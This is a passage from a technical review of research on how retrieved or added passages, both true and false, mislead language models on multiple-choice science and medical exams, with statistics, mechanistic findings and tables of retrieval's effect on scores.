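A model can answer correctly closed-book by luck, and that guess is then counted as knowledge in the lure rate. The closed-book results suggest that lucky guesses were common. Over all 959 questions, the models chose the gold answer 47.9% of the time, the lure 22.6%, and each of the other two wrong options about 10%. If a guessing model picks the gold answer about as often as it picks a wrong option, between 10 and 23 of the 47.9 percentage points came from lucky guesses.

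Wang and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the order of the options by presenting each of the same 200 questions with its option texts in three different orders. A model that tends to pick B when it doesn't know the answer will be right only when the correct answer is in position B. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all three orders, about 62% of those it had answered correctly in the original order.

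On these questions, the lure rate fell from 27.7% to 18.4% for out-of-scope passages and from 71.1% to 55.3% for false passages. Averaging over the three orders gave similar rates, 17.6% and 57.9%. Without OLMo-2-13B, the averages were 9.5% and 56.3%.

The most likely reason for the drop is that the stricter rule removes lucky guesses, which have the narrowest margins. The rule also changes the mix of questions, as Wang and colleagues point out, so guessing may not explain the whole drop. Out-of-scope passages still misled the five more typical models on roughly one in ten of the questions they answered reliably. A false passage misled them on more than half, so one sentence can often overcome the margin of even a consistently correct answer.

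### True hints chosen to mislead

Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (*TruthTrap*, 2026) found a larger effect from true statements, partly because they selected statements that were likely to mislead. Their 1,000 questions, in Farsi and English, are about Iran and based on Wikipedia. One asks which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from, and the answer is Switzerland. The misleading hint correctly states that he married a German student in 1931, but she was his second wife.

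With such hints, the average accuracy of nine models fell from 48.3% to 22.8% in English and from 48.4% to 24.7% in Farsi. This is a drop of about 25 percentage points, or roughly half of the correct answers, though Shafiei and colleagues describe it as a drop of 25%. The English score with hints is below the 25% expected from guessing. The share of answers matching the hint rose from 22.7% to 67.1% in English and from 22.1% to 65.7% in Farsi.

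These shares are not comparable with MisleadQA's lure rates. They include every question, not just those the models had answered correctly, and a hint can more easily sway a model that cannot answer the question without it. Annotators also replaced hints they considered too vague or not misleading enough, and the prompt introduced each hint as "a piece of information". An ordinary search would return a mix of weaker and stronger passages, without such an introduction.

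Shafiei and colleagues also asked the models to rate each hint as true, false or uncertain. Every hint was true, but in English the models rated them true only 45% of the time. The models were no less likely to follow a hint they rated false or uncertain. In English, adding the hint changed a model's answer on 38% of the questions where the model rated the hint true, 44% where it rated the hint false, and 50% where it rated the hint uncertain.

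This odd pattern could arise when a model only slightly prefers one option over the others. A model that cannot judge a fact about Jamalzadeh's second marriage probably knows little about his first, so even a passage that weakly favours another option can change its answer. The same would apply to medical questions about rare diseases, where retrieval can help a model most but can also mislead it most easily.

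### Repetition and strength of evidence

A search usually returns several passages, and if they resemble the question in the same way, many of them may support the same wrong option. Each passage should shift the model's choice further if it is independent evidence, but should add almost nothing if it only restates the same source as another passage.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether models make this distinction. The dataset has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, each with about nine web documents. On 200 of the questions, Naphade gave four models up to ten texts that opposed their closed-book answer, using either different documents or paraphrases of a single one.

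Across the four models, different documents changed the answer on 63% to 68% of questions, and paraphrases changed it on 70% to 77%. When a model did switch, however, it took fewer different documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). For Llama 3.1 70B, different documents were more effective when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

A language model wrote the paraphrases, which may be more clearly argued than paragraphs cut from web pages, so some of their advantage could come from better writing rather than repetition. Still, the models discounted repeated evidence far less than they should have.

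The models changed their answers less often when the prompt already contained one document on each side. In that setting, different documents influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, while some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. Document order had a much smaller effect than in MisleadQA. Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting that answer came first.

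Naphade's experiments show that repetition can outweigh variety, but not whether a well-supported document can outweigh several poorly supported ones. Language models labelled each document strong, medium or weak according to its citations and expert testimony, but Naphade considered the labels too subjective to use.

Asking the model which document influenced its answer is unreliable. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find the one whose removal changed the answer's probability most. Llama 3.1 70B named that document on only 26% of 200 questions. Random choice would be right about 11% of the time, since each question had about nine documents.

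### What happens inside the model

Most research on what inside a model causes its choice to shift uses irrelevant sentences or arbitrary numbers rather than passages that support a wrong option. This research explains parts of the shift, and some of it applies to misleading passages only by analogy.

All the models here are transformers, which keep a vector for each token of the prompt. Components called attention heads carry information between tokens. At the final position, where the model predicts its answer, a head gives each token in the prompt a weight and adds up the information it takes from them:

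$$o = \sum_p \alpha_p v_p, \qquad \sum_p \alpha_p = 1$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the weight on token $p$ and $v_p$ is the information taken from it. Because a head's weights add up to one, more attention to one passage leaves less for the question and the other passages.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, worked out how severe this competition could become. Their simplified model has one piece of deciding evidence and $N$ competing items with random, independent scores. If too little attention reaches the evidence, accuracy is no better than a baseline $a_0$. Accuracy then has an upper limit:

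$$A_N \le a_0 + (1 - a_0)\,\Phi(t)^N$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a single competing item scores too low to take the necessary attention away, and it rises with the evidence's lead, $t$. When $t = 2$, $\Phi(t)$ is 0.977, so with a baseline of 25% the limit on accuracy is about 85% with ten competing items and 33% with a hundred. Each item is unlikely to take the attention away, but the chance that at least one does grows with the number of items, $N$. To keep accuracy high, the lead must grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$.

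This result was proved for a simplified attention head rather than observed in a real one. Retrieved passages may do more harm than the random items in the theorem, because the retriever chose them for resembling the question. Ghaffari and colleagues kept prompt length fixed and found that accuracy fell most when the competing items had the same format as the evidence. Their finding fits the theorem but doesn't prove that attention caused the drop.

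Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) examined attention directly in *Lost in the Noise*. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant details added, such as the probable weight of a cat. The model attended far more to those details on the problems it got wrong than on those it got right. This is a correlation, so attention to the irrelevant details may have caused the errors, or the model's attention may have spread across the whole prompt because it was already failing to solve the problem.

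Researchers can test for a cause by changing something inside the model and observing what happens to the answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used this method on five open-weight models to study why irrelevant text placed before a prompt lowered the logit of the correct answer. With the prompt "The capital of Germany is", adding the sentence "Computers are useful" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, while adding a statement that Munich is the capital lowered it by 2.6.

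Their example also includes a true sentence about another case, "The capital of France is Paris", which raised Berlin's logit by 1.8. Kukreja and colleagues explain that such a sentence demonstrates the task. But the model's answer depends on the difference between the options' logits, and this figure is only for Berlin. If Paris were also an option, the sentence might raise its logit even more. A misleading passage can thus raise the gold answer's logit and still lead the model to choose a wrong option.

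As one part of the process, some attention heads copy the identity of words in the added text to the final position. When Kukreja and colleagues replaced the information at one word while keeping the attention weights fixed, these heads' output moved towards the replacement word. This intervention shows that the heads copy, but it does not measure how much copying contributes to wrong answers.

The model's choice also changes partly because the question itself gives the right answer less support. Kukreja and colleagues found that, with the irrelevant sentence added, the model's information about Germany remained essentially unchanged at the word "Germany", but less of it reached the final position. They call the heads in which this happens intrusion heads. In these heads, "Berlin" lost support because the words of the question contributed less. The added text promoted its own words and had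 almost no direct effect on "Berlin".

If this holds for misleading passages, they mainly keep the model from using its parametric knowledge rather than erasing it. The breakdown into contributions is correlational, since it measures which answer each head's output points towards without changing anything in the model.

To test for a cause, Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending from the final position to the added text. The blocked attention went to the rest of the prompt. If a head had given a share $a$ of its attention to the added text, its contributions from the rest of the prompt grew by a factor of $1/(1-a)$, so a share of 40% would make them 1.67 times as large.

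On four tasks with distracting material, this recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy. It recovered 63% on one of them, PubMedQA, which asks biomedical questions about research abstracts. The models kept most of the benefit of helpful text, so these heads do cause part of the harm. In another test, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the whole vector at the final position, in one layer, with the vector from a prompt without the distracting material. This recovered 97.6% on average, but it is useful only as a diagnostic because it requires knowing in advance which text to leave out.

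Other interventions show that the added text affects the model's choice through more than one route. Kukreja and colleagues restored the original output of all the attention heads in the middle layers, which recovered 41% to 90% of the logit the correct answer had lost. Blocking only those heads' attention from the final position to the added text recovered almost none of it. Restoring the output also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of helpful passages, so the middle layers are involved in the effects of both helpful and harmful text.

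The heads that Kukreja and colleagues identified barely overlap with those that earlier researchers linked to repeating words from a prompt. The rise in the lure's logit and the fall in the gold answer's logit may therefore have partly separate causes, and a passage that names the lure could trigger both.

A model can't answer a multiple-choice question by copying alone, because it has to produce a letter and the passage contains only the option's content. The experiment by Owusu and colleagues covers the step from content to letter, since the slot-machine number changed the logits of the letters. They ranked the connections between components by their estimated influence on this change. Then they ran the control prompt, kept the highest-ranked connections as they were, and replaced everything else with values from the prompt containing the number.

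A small share of the connections preserved most of the original preference. On a scale where 1 is the best possible recovery, the best method scored between 0.92 and 0.97 when it selected connections, while methods that selected whole components scored between 0.36 and 0.71. The influence seems to follow particular paths rather than sit in a few biased components. Those paths were in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models and in earlier layers of the Llama models, so a correction designed for one family may not work for another.

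### Similar documents and longer reasoning

The models in MisleadQA answered with a single letter. A model that reasons in writing could use the extra steps either to reject an unsuitable passage or to follow it. Lee and colleagues tested seven reasoning models from 2025 on eleven benchmarks, adding random documents, unrelated chat histories, or documents that resembled the question.

One of Lee and colleagues' benchmarks was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote documents that used the concepts in each question but did not help to answer it, and the researchers discarded any that changed or revealed the answer. Because these documents were not retrieved by a search or written to support a particular wrong option, the results show the effect of distracting text in general.

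| Model | No added text | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Similar documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 68.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 71.0 | 51.6 | 64.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.7 | 39.9 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 30.0 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 27.4 |

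The scores are pass@k percentages, which estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, so they are not directly comparable with ordinary accuracy. Every model scored lower with every kind of added text. Similar documents lowered the average score by about 8 points and random ones by about 12. Similar documents lowered scores more than random ones for four of the seven models, though the difference was tiny for DeepSeek-R1-0528. Random documents lowered scores more for the other three.

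Passages that resembled the question were therefore not reliably more harmful on GPQA. However, a different analysis by Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell and the models' reasoning grew longer as the added text became more similar to the question. They measured similarity by the cosine between the two texts' vectors and sorted the pairs into five groups. Longer documents did not lead to longer reasoning, so the amount of text does not explain the increase. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models treat similar documents as useful even when they are not, and reason about them at length.

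However, the groups mix all three kinds of added text. Documents written to resemble the questions probably fill the most similar groups, and random documents the least similar, so the groups may differ in more than similarity. The pattern also doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more when a document has already confused it. In a related test, Lee and colleagues added up to ten similar documents per question and found that the models' predictions of the next word became steadily less certain. In the log-odds account, lower certainty often means narrower margins, so the next passage would more easily change the models' answers.

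Some of the points lost on GPQA may come from something other than wrong choices. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 17.4% with random documents, which is worse than guessing, so some of its responses were probably unfinished or unreadable.

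## What retrieval does to scores on science and medical exams

Retrieval raises an exam score when it changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. That balance depends partly on the passages and partly on how many answers the model already had right, so the same search can raise one model's score and lower another's.

### Four outcomes for each question

Each question falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model's closed-book answer is right and whether its answer after retrieval is right. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions both ways.

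| | Right after retrieval | Wrong after retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right closed-book** | 760 | 40 (harmful flips) | 800 |
| **Wrong closed-book** | 40 (helpful flips) | 160 | 200 |
| **Total** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The score is 80% both times, although 80 answers changed between right and wrong. The model may also have changed its answer on some of the 160 questions it got wrong both times, since switching from one wrong option to another doesn't affect the score.

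Let $K$ be the share of questions the model gets right closed-book, which includes some lucky guesses, and let $U = 1 - K$ be the rest. If retrieval turns a share $h$ of the wrong answers right and a share $d$ of the right answers wrong, the score changes by

$$\Delta = U h - K d$$

In the example, $h$ is 20% and $d$ is 5%, so the two terms cancel. With the same two rates, a model that starts at 50% would gain 7.5 points and a model that starts at 95% would lose 3.75. Rearranging the formula gives the break-even point. Retrieval raises the score only if

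$$K < \frac{h}{h + d}$$

which is 80% here. In practice the rates differ between models too. A stronger model may resist bad passages better, and the few questions it still gets wrong may be ones that a search rarely helps with.

Some flips are due to chance. If $F$ answers flip on an exam of $N$ questions, and each flip is equally likely to raise or lower the score, the score change has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{F}/N$. For the 80 flips above, that is 0.9 points. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 20 flips would give a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a gain or loss of 4 points there could easily be luck.

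### Testing whether errors follow the passages

If retrieved passages mislead a model, its wrong answers after retrieval should match the option the passages support more often than its closed-book preferences predict. This test is more specific than counting harmful flips, which show that retrieval did damage but not that the passages led the model to choose a particular wrong option.

The closed-book comparison is necessary because models do not pick wrong options at random. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, recorded the probabilities that 189 language models gave to every option on 31,554 questions. The questions came from 14 benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, GPQA Diamond and MedQA, and the models answered without retrieved text or written reasoning. The analysis builds on the nominal response model, a formula from educational testing that gives each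 option its own curve:

$$p_k(\theta) = \frac{\exp(a_k \theta + c_k)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j \theta + c_j)}$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's general ability, $c_k$ is the basic appeal of option $k$, and $a_k$ describes how that appeal changes with ability. A distractor can therefore attract models with partial knowledge but not stronger ones. Saturn is such a distractor in an ARC-Challenge question whose answer is the Sun.

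On average, knowing which option a model chose gave about twice as much statistical information about its ability as knowing only whether it was right. Knowing which wrong option it chose added information on all 14 benchmarks. Fei and colleagues also ranked models using only their wrong answers, and this ranking nearly matched the one from the full data, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Some of that agreement may come from knowing which questions each model missed, but if errors were random, the choice of wrong option would not add information.

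To run the test, let $\ell_i$ be the wrong option that the passages for question $i$ support, and let $p_i$ be the model's closed-book probabilities. Over the $n$ errors the model makes with these passages, the expected share that land on the supported option is

$$E = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i(\ell_i)}{1 - p_i(g_i)}$$

where $g_i$ is the gold answer. The evidence that passages mislead is the amount by which the observed share exceeds $E$.

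Suppose that, without retrieved passages, a model gives the gold answer a probability of 0.70, the supported distractor 0.20, and the other two distractors 0.05 each. Two thirds of its errors should then fall on the supported distractor even if the passages have no effect. If 70 of 100 errors fell there, a researcher who expected an even split among the three distractors would see about twice the expected number. Based on the model's own probabilities, the expected number is 67, and the excess of three is well within chance.

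Natural retrieval makes this confusion likely, because retrievers and reader models tend to favour the same neighbouring case. The model in the anaemia example and those in MisleadQA already favoured the lure over the other wrong options before they were given any passages.

The test needs closed-book probabilities averaged over several option orders, and a label for each set of passages from a judge who cannot see the gold answer. Chang and colleagues collected labels of this kind for MedQA but published only summaries of them. These summaries are not enough to work out the test's result, but they put an upper limit on how common strongly misleading sets could have been.

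### Medical exams with textbook passages

In Chang and colleagues' tests, single-query retrieval lowered the scores of all four main reader models on both medical exams. The models reasoned in writing both with and without retrieval.

| Reader | MedQA, closed-book | MedQA, with passages | MMLU-Med, closed-book | MMLU-Med, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 55.6% | 66.3% | 64.5% |
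| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 66.8% | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8% | 71.3% | 82.9% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 84.1% | 82.7% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| **Average** | **71.0%** | **69.1%** | **78.6%** | **77.5%** |

The losses range from 0.3 to 2.4 points. The smallest is a difference of three questions, which is not meaningful on its own. It is more convincing that all eight comparisons show a loss, although the four models read the same passages for the same questions, so their results are not independent.

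Retrieval also lowered Qwen3-4B's MedQA score in several further runs. When Chang and colleagues rotated the options through four orders, retrieval lowered the score in every order, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. With 3 to 30 passages, the model scored between 70.3% and 72.3%, below its closed-book 72.8%. Replacing the textbooks with PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, lowered the score further, to 68.7%. In a separate run to measure speed, however, the loss was only 0.4 points, so its size is uncertain.

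The same pattern appeared earlier in MIRAGE, a benchmark for medical retrieval that Xiong and colleagues published in 2024. Chang and colleagues report that in a MIRAGE setup that merged the rankings of several retrievers, retrieval lowered MedQA accuracy for five of six models, including GPT-4. It helped all six on questions based on the research literature, probably because a search can find a paper that answers such a question directly. MedQA questions, by contrast, usually describe a patient whose case is not in any textbook.

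### Small losses on many known answers

Chang and colleagues' data also provide a rough version of the four-cell table. In their own search method, the model gives a provisional answer before searching, and they split the results by whether that answer was right. The table combines results from both exams and all four models.

| First guess | Number of answers | Right in the closed-book run | Right with passages | Difference |
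|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6,888 | 88.9% | 85.5% | −3.4 points |
| Wrong or unreadable | 2,560 | 35.7% | 39.3% | +3.6 points |

Retrieval helped about as much where the first guess was wrong as it hurt where the first guess was right, but right first guesses were 2.7 times as common. Weighted by the number of questions in each group, retrieval lost 2.5 points (about 234 right answers) and gained 1.0 point (about 92), for a net loss of 1.5 points.

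Of the right first guesses, 14.5% became wrong with retrieval, but 11.1% also became wrong in a second attempt without passages (the closed-book column). A different prompt and a fresh chain of reasoning were enough to change those answers. A fair count therefore needs the closed-book run, because comparing first guesses only with the answers after retrieval would attribute all 14.5% to the passages.

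These differences are still net figures. Within each row, retrieval probably flipped more answers than the difference suggests, some in each direction.

### Which passages did the damage

GPT-4.1 labelled each set of passages by how well it supported the gold answer, and these labels show which groups of questions account for the change in score. Chang and colleagues then compared accuracy with and without passages on the same questions, so that passages wouldn't look harmful just because their questions were hard. This table covers Qwen3-4B on MedQA with single-query retrieval, and its last column is each group's change in accuracy multiplied by its share of the questions.

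| Label | Share of questions | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with passages | Change in points | Effect on total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 6.0% | 84.4% | 93.5% | +9.1 | +0.5 |
| Useful | 24.0% | 79.7% | 85.6% | +5.9 | +1.4 |
| Not useful | 70.0% | 69.4% | 64.5% | −4.9 | −3.4 |

Good passages helped more per question than poor ones hurt, but poor ones were more than twice as common. The search also found its best passages for questions the model mostly got right without them, since closed-book accuracy was 84.4% on the questions with entailed sets. On MMLU-Med, 51.3% of the sets from single-query retrieval were "not useful", which may partly explain why the average loss was smaller there.

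Averaged over four models and ten retrieval methods, accuracy with "not useful" passage sets was 5.7 points lower on MedQA and 3.4 points lower on MMLU-Med than closed-book accuracy on the same questions. It was 6.8 and 5.1 points higher with entailed sets, and 4.3 and 2.0 points higher with useful sets.

The judge, GPT-4.1, was more reliable at separating useful sets from the rest than at telling the two better labels apart. The first distinction matters most for the loss. Two of the researchers labelled 60 sets themselves, and one of them agreed with GPT-4.1 on whether a set was useful at all in 87% of cases and on the exact label in 63%.

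"Not useful" covers both background text and text that favours a wrong option, so the loss of 4.9 points could come from either. Chang and colleagues also ran the judge without showing it the gold answer. It chose the option that the passages best supported, or answered that it was unsure, and then labelled the set of passages by how well it supported that choice. For single-query retrieval on MedQA, 39.9% of sets entailed or strongly supported some option. The chosen option was correct for 96.4% of the sets that entailed it and 87.2% of those that strongly supported it.

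Between 3.6% and 12.8% of these strongly supportive sets therefore favoured a wrong option, depending on how many were of each type. That is 1.4% to 5.1% of all MedQA questions, or 18 to 65 out of 1,273.

Those 65 sets alone probably cannot account for the damage. Qwen3-4B answered a net 44 fewer questions correctly when given the "not useful" sets. If its accuracy on the 65 questions would have been about 69% without passages, it had about 45 right answers to lose, and retrieval would have had to make almost all of them wrong. In MisleadQA, true passages about another case made the models lose 43% of their correct answers. At that rate, the 65 sets would account for about 19 of the 44.

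The remaining losses could come from passage sets that only slightly favour a wrong option, or from text that favours no option but disrupts the model's reasoning. The estimate of 65 could also be too low. GPT-4.1, the judge in the main evaluation, answers 93% of MedQA questions correctly without passages, and a judge that can answer a question unaided may rate text as supporting the correct option when that text would mislead a weaker model.

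### Mixed results on science exams

Ordinary retrieval does not consistently raise or lower scores on graduate-level science questions. *RAISE* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary retrieval as a baseline for a more elaborate search method. The retriever, DPR, used the question as its query and returned ten 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Question set | Reader | Closed-book | With passages |
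|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Mistral Small 3.1 | 42.4% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o mini | 40.9% | 40.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| SuperGPQA, science, hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| SuperGPQA, science, medium | Llama 3.1 8B | 15.1% | 12.6% |
| SuperGPQA, engineering, hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4% | 25.2% |
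| MMLU-Pro biology | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9% | 54.4% |
| MMLU college chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 43.0% |

The largest GPQA gain, for Mistral Small 3.1, is seven questions out of 198. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if only seven answers had switched between right and wrong, all of them to right, but a gain of seven would be unremarkable if 20 or more had switched. Oh and colleagues don't report how many switched, so their result neither confirms a benefit nor rules out harm. Llama's scores on the two hard SuperGPQA sets are lower than guessing would give even with ten options, so they are a poor measure of how it uses evidence.

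Results for stronger models are similarly mixed. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested three models on GPQA Diamond, giving them the top three results from different collections. They averaged four attempts per question and removed documents that overlapped heavily with the exam.

| Source of passages | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
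|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Random passages | 83.3% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Wikipedia, first version | 84.3% | 71.7% | 80.3% |
| Wikipedia, second version | 85.9% | 72.2% | 78.3% |
| Mathematical web pages | 82.8% | 69.2% | 75.8% |
| Stack Exchange | 83.3% | 34.3% | 76.8% |
| CompactDS | 82.8% | 67.7% | 77.3% |
| Live web search | 84.8% | 59.6% | 79.8% |

Both versions of Wikipedia raised all three scores, by 0.5 to 3.0 points. Mathematical web pages lowered all three by 1.0 to 1.5. Random passages lowered scores by at most a point, far less than random documents did in Lee and colleagues' GPQA test, so adding a little text did not do much harm by itself here. Most of the other changes also amount to only a few questions, and with so many collections compared, some would seem to help or hurt by chance.

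With Stack Exchange passages, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 70.7% to 34.3%. That drop is far too large to be chance, but misleading passages probably didn't cause it. The other two models lost only half a point each with the same collection. Also, gpt-oss-120b lost 20 points on a programming test when it was given mathematical web pages, and that test has no wrong options for a passage to support. Unfinished or unreadable answers could explain both drops. Counting those answers separately, and checking which options the model chose in the rest, would show whether they do.

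Lyu and colleagues built CompactDS, a collection of more than 639 million documents, to make retrieval work on hard exams. They introduced it in the 2025 paper *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*. Arabzadeh and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that retrieval mainly helps weaker models. In their own GPQA test, retrieving from CompactDS lowered two scores and left the third unchanged.

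This result does not refute the earlier gains, because stronger models have fewer wrong answers to correct, and Arabzadeh and colleagues searched CompactDS through an existing service with a different retriever from the one they used for most other collections. Their test does show that a large, broad collection is not enough to help every model.

### Conditions under which retrieval raises scores

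Retrieval helps most when the model knows little and the collection contains the answer. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) creates such a case with short-answer rather than multiple-choice questions, based on recent Wikipedia articles. On the single-step questions, eight models scored 8% to 39% without retrieval and 74% to 84% with it.

They also split the results by whether each model knew the answer and whether the search had found all the supporting documents. The ranges in the table cover the eight models and leave out questions with a deliberately false premise.

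| | Search found all the documents | Search missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book, not right with retrieval | 3–12% | 10–32% |
| Wrong closed-book, right with retrieval | 82–88% | 40–54% |

Failed searches still often helped, perhaps because other documents contained the answer. But after a failed search, models also missed up to a third of the questions they could answer without retrieval. In some of these cases the model replied "I don't know", which the prompt allowed.

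Do and colleagues conclude from results like these that leading models are reliable readers and that better retrieval offers the larger gains. That is reasonable for questions on which a model starts at 8% or 39%. But with a helpful rate of 50% and a harmful rate of 20%, both within the ranges for failed searches, those searches would lower the score of any model that gets more than about 71% closed-book. A model that starts at 95% would lose about 16 points on questions where the search failed. The rates on a multiple-choice exam could be quite different, but the calculation shows how models that look robust on unfamiliar facts could still do badly on a familiar exam.

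The content of the collection matters as well as its coverage. The best GPQA results in Arabzadeh and colleagues' experiments came from retrieving notes on how to solve other problems. A reasoning model worked through about 59,000 problems, mostly in mathematics. A smaller model then rewrote that reasoning as short procedures, central ideas, or warnings about likely mistakes. For each exam question, the search returned the three closest notes.

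With the best type of note for each model, GPT-5 rose from 83.8% to 87.4%, gpt-oss-120b from 70.7% to 74.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 77.3% to 80.8%. These gains are only seven or eight questions each, and picking the best of three types makes them look larger. The complete, unedited reasoning lowered all three scores, so condensing it probably helped. Notes on method may also be less likely to mention a wrong option than an encyclopaedia article about a similar substance, although the experiment did not test this.

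The studies also used different prompts. Chang and colleagues called the passages "the relevant documents" in their prompt and asked for a definite answer, even though 70% of the MedQA sets were not useful. Arabzadeh and colleagues presented the retrieved text as hints, and Do and colleagues let the model decline to answer.

In Chang and colleagues' tests, single-query retrieval from a general web collection raised the four models' average on MMLU-Pro from 51.6% to 53.3%, while the same type of search in medical textbooks lowered their average on both medical exams. The subjects, collection and retriever all differed between these tests. The models' closed-book scores were also much lower on MMLU-Pro, which left more wrong answers for retrieval to correct.

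## Small and large models

A larger model usually answers more questions correctly from memory, so retrieval has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. Model size may also affect how often a misleading passage changes an answer that would have been right, and how well the model uses a good passage. A claim that large models are more "robust" to retrieval could refer to any of these differences.

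A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Size is most clearly tied to closed-book knowledge. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, Artificial Analysis sees a strong link among open-weight models between size and accuracy on its test of factual knowledge. The evidence on whether size helps models resist bad passages and use good ones is much less consistent.

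### Models with up to 8 billion parameters

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, measured losses on questions the models could already answer separately from gains on questions they could not. The main experiment used four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. The general-knowledge questions came from two public sets and required short written answers rather than a choice of options.

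Each model first answered without passages, and a question counted as known if the answer matched the reference exactly. The model then answered with passages that an embedding retriever had found in a 2% sample of Wikipedia. In a further run, the top passage always contained the text of the correct answer. The table gives the results for three of the models on the 756 questions for which the sample contained such a passage.

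| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions known closed-book | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Known answers lost, ordinary retrieval | 64.0% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
| Known answers lost, answer in top passage | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.6% |
| Unknown questions gained, ordinary retrieval | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown questions gained, answer in top passage | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |

The 360-million-parameter model knew only 11 of the questions and got every question wrong once it had passages.

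Without retrieval, the 7B model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly. With ordinary retrieval, it got 51.2% of those wrong, which took 9.5 points off its score. It also correctly answered 8.0% of the other 81.5%, which added 6.5 points. The net effect was a loss of 3.0 points.

The same sum gives −1.6 points for the 1.5B model. The 7B model kept more of its known answers and gained more new ones, but its score fell further because it knew twice as many answers to begin with. If it had known only 9% of the answers, its rates of keeping and gaining answers would have produced a gain of 2.7 points. When the top passage contained the answer, the 7B model gained 4.2 points.

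The direction of these trends is more believable than the size of the losses, because exact matching marks a correct answer wrong if the model wraps it in a sentence. One response scored as an error began "According to the context, the Eiffel Tower was constructed between 1887 and 1889". The model's answer to every known question had already passed the exact-match test once, so a change of wording could only lower the score there. Looser scoring would have raised the 7B model's 14.6% to about 21%.

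Few of the errors appear to come from passages drawing the model towards a wrong answer. When the top passage contained the answer, 24% of the 7B model's errors were refusals, and Pandey classed 61% as ignoring the passage because they had so little in common with it. The prompt told the models to answer from the context, which may have encouraged refusals. However, in a smaller test, a prompt that let the 3B model fall back on its own knowledge barely helped. The model scored 12.5% with that prompt, 12.0% with the original and 19.5% with no passages.

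A passage that contains the answer's text is not always good evidence. If a question asks which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, any passage that mentions Denmark contains the answer's text, even if it doesn't mention Jutland.

Other small models have used relevant text far better. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Caldas and de Souza, 2025) tested 13 models on 300 questions based on news reports. When the prompt contained only relevant documents, the 7B model Nous Hermes 2 answered 95.8% correctly and its 70B successor 96.5%. Any response that contained the required words counted as correct.

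Size mattered more when irrelevant documents made up 80% of the text. The two 70B models lost 15 and 19 points, while four open-weight models with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters lost between 22 and 33. Among these smaller models, the larger ones did not always lose less. Llama 3 8B lost slightly more than the 3.8B Phi-3 Mini. Some of the loss may come from missing evidence, because the prompt had a fixed maximum length and adding irrelevant documents left less room for relevant ones.

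### Closed-book scores and gains on MMLU-Pro

On MMLU-Pro, single-query retrieval helped weak models and slightly hurt the strongest. Chang and colleagues tested the models on all 12,032 questions, using passages from a general web collection. The last column of the table shows how accuracy would have changed if every model had corrected 6% of its wrong answers and switched 3% of its right answers to wrong ones.

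| Reader | Closed-book | With passages | Change | Change at fixed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.2% | 27.0% | +3.8 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 46.9% | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 66.7% | +1.5 | +0.1 |
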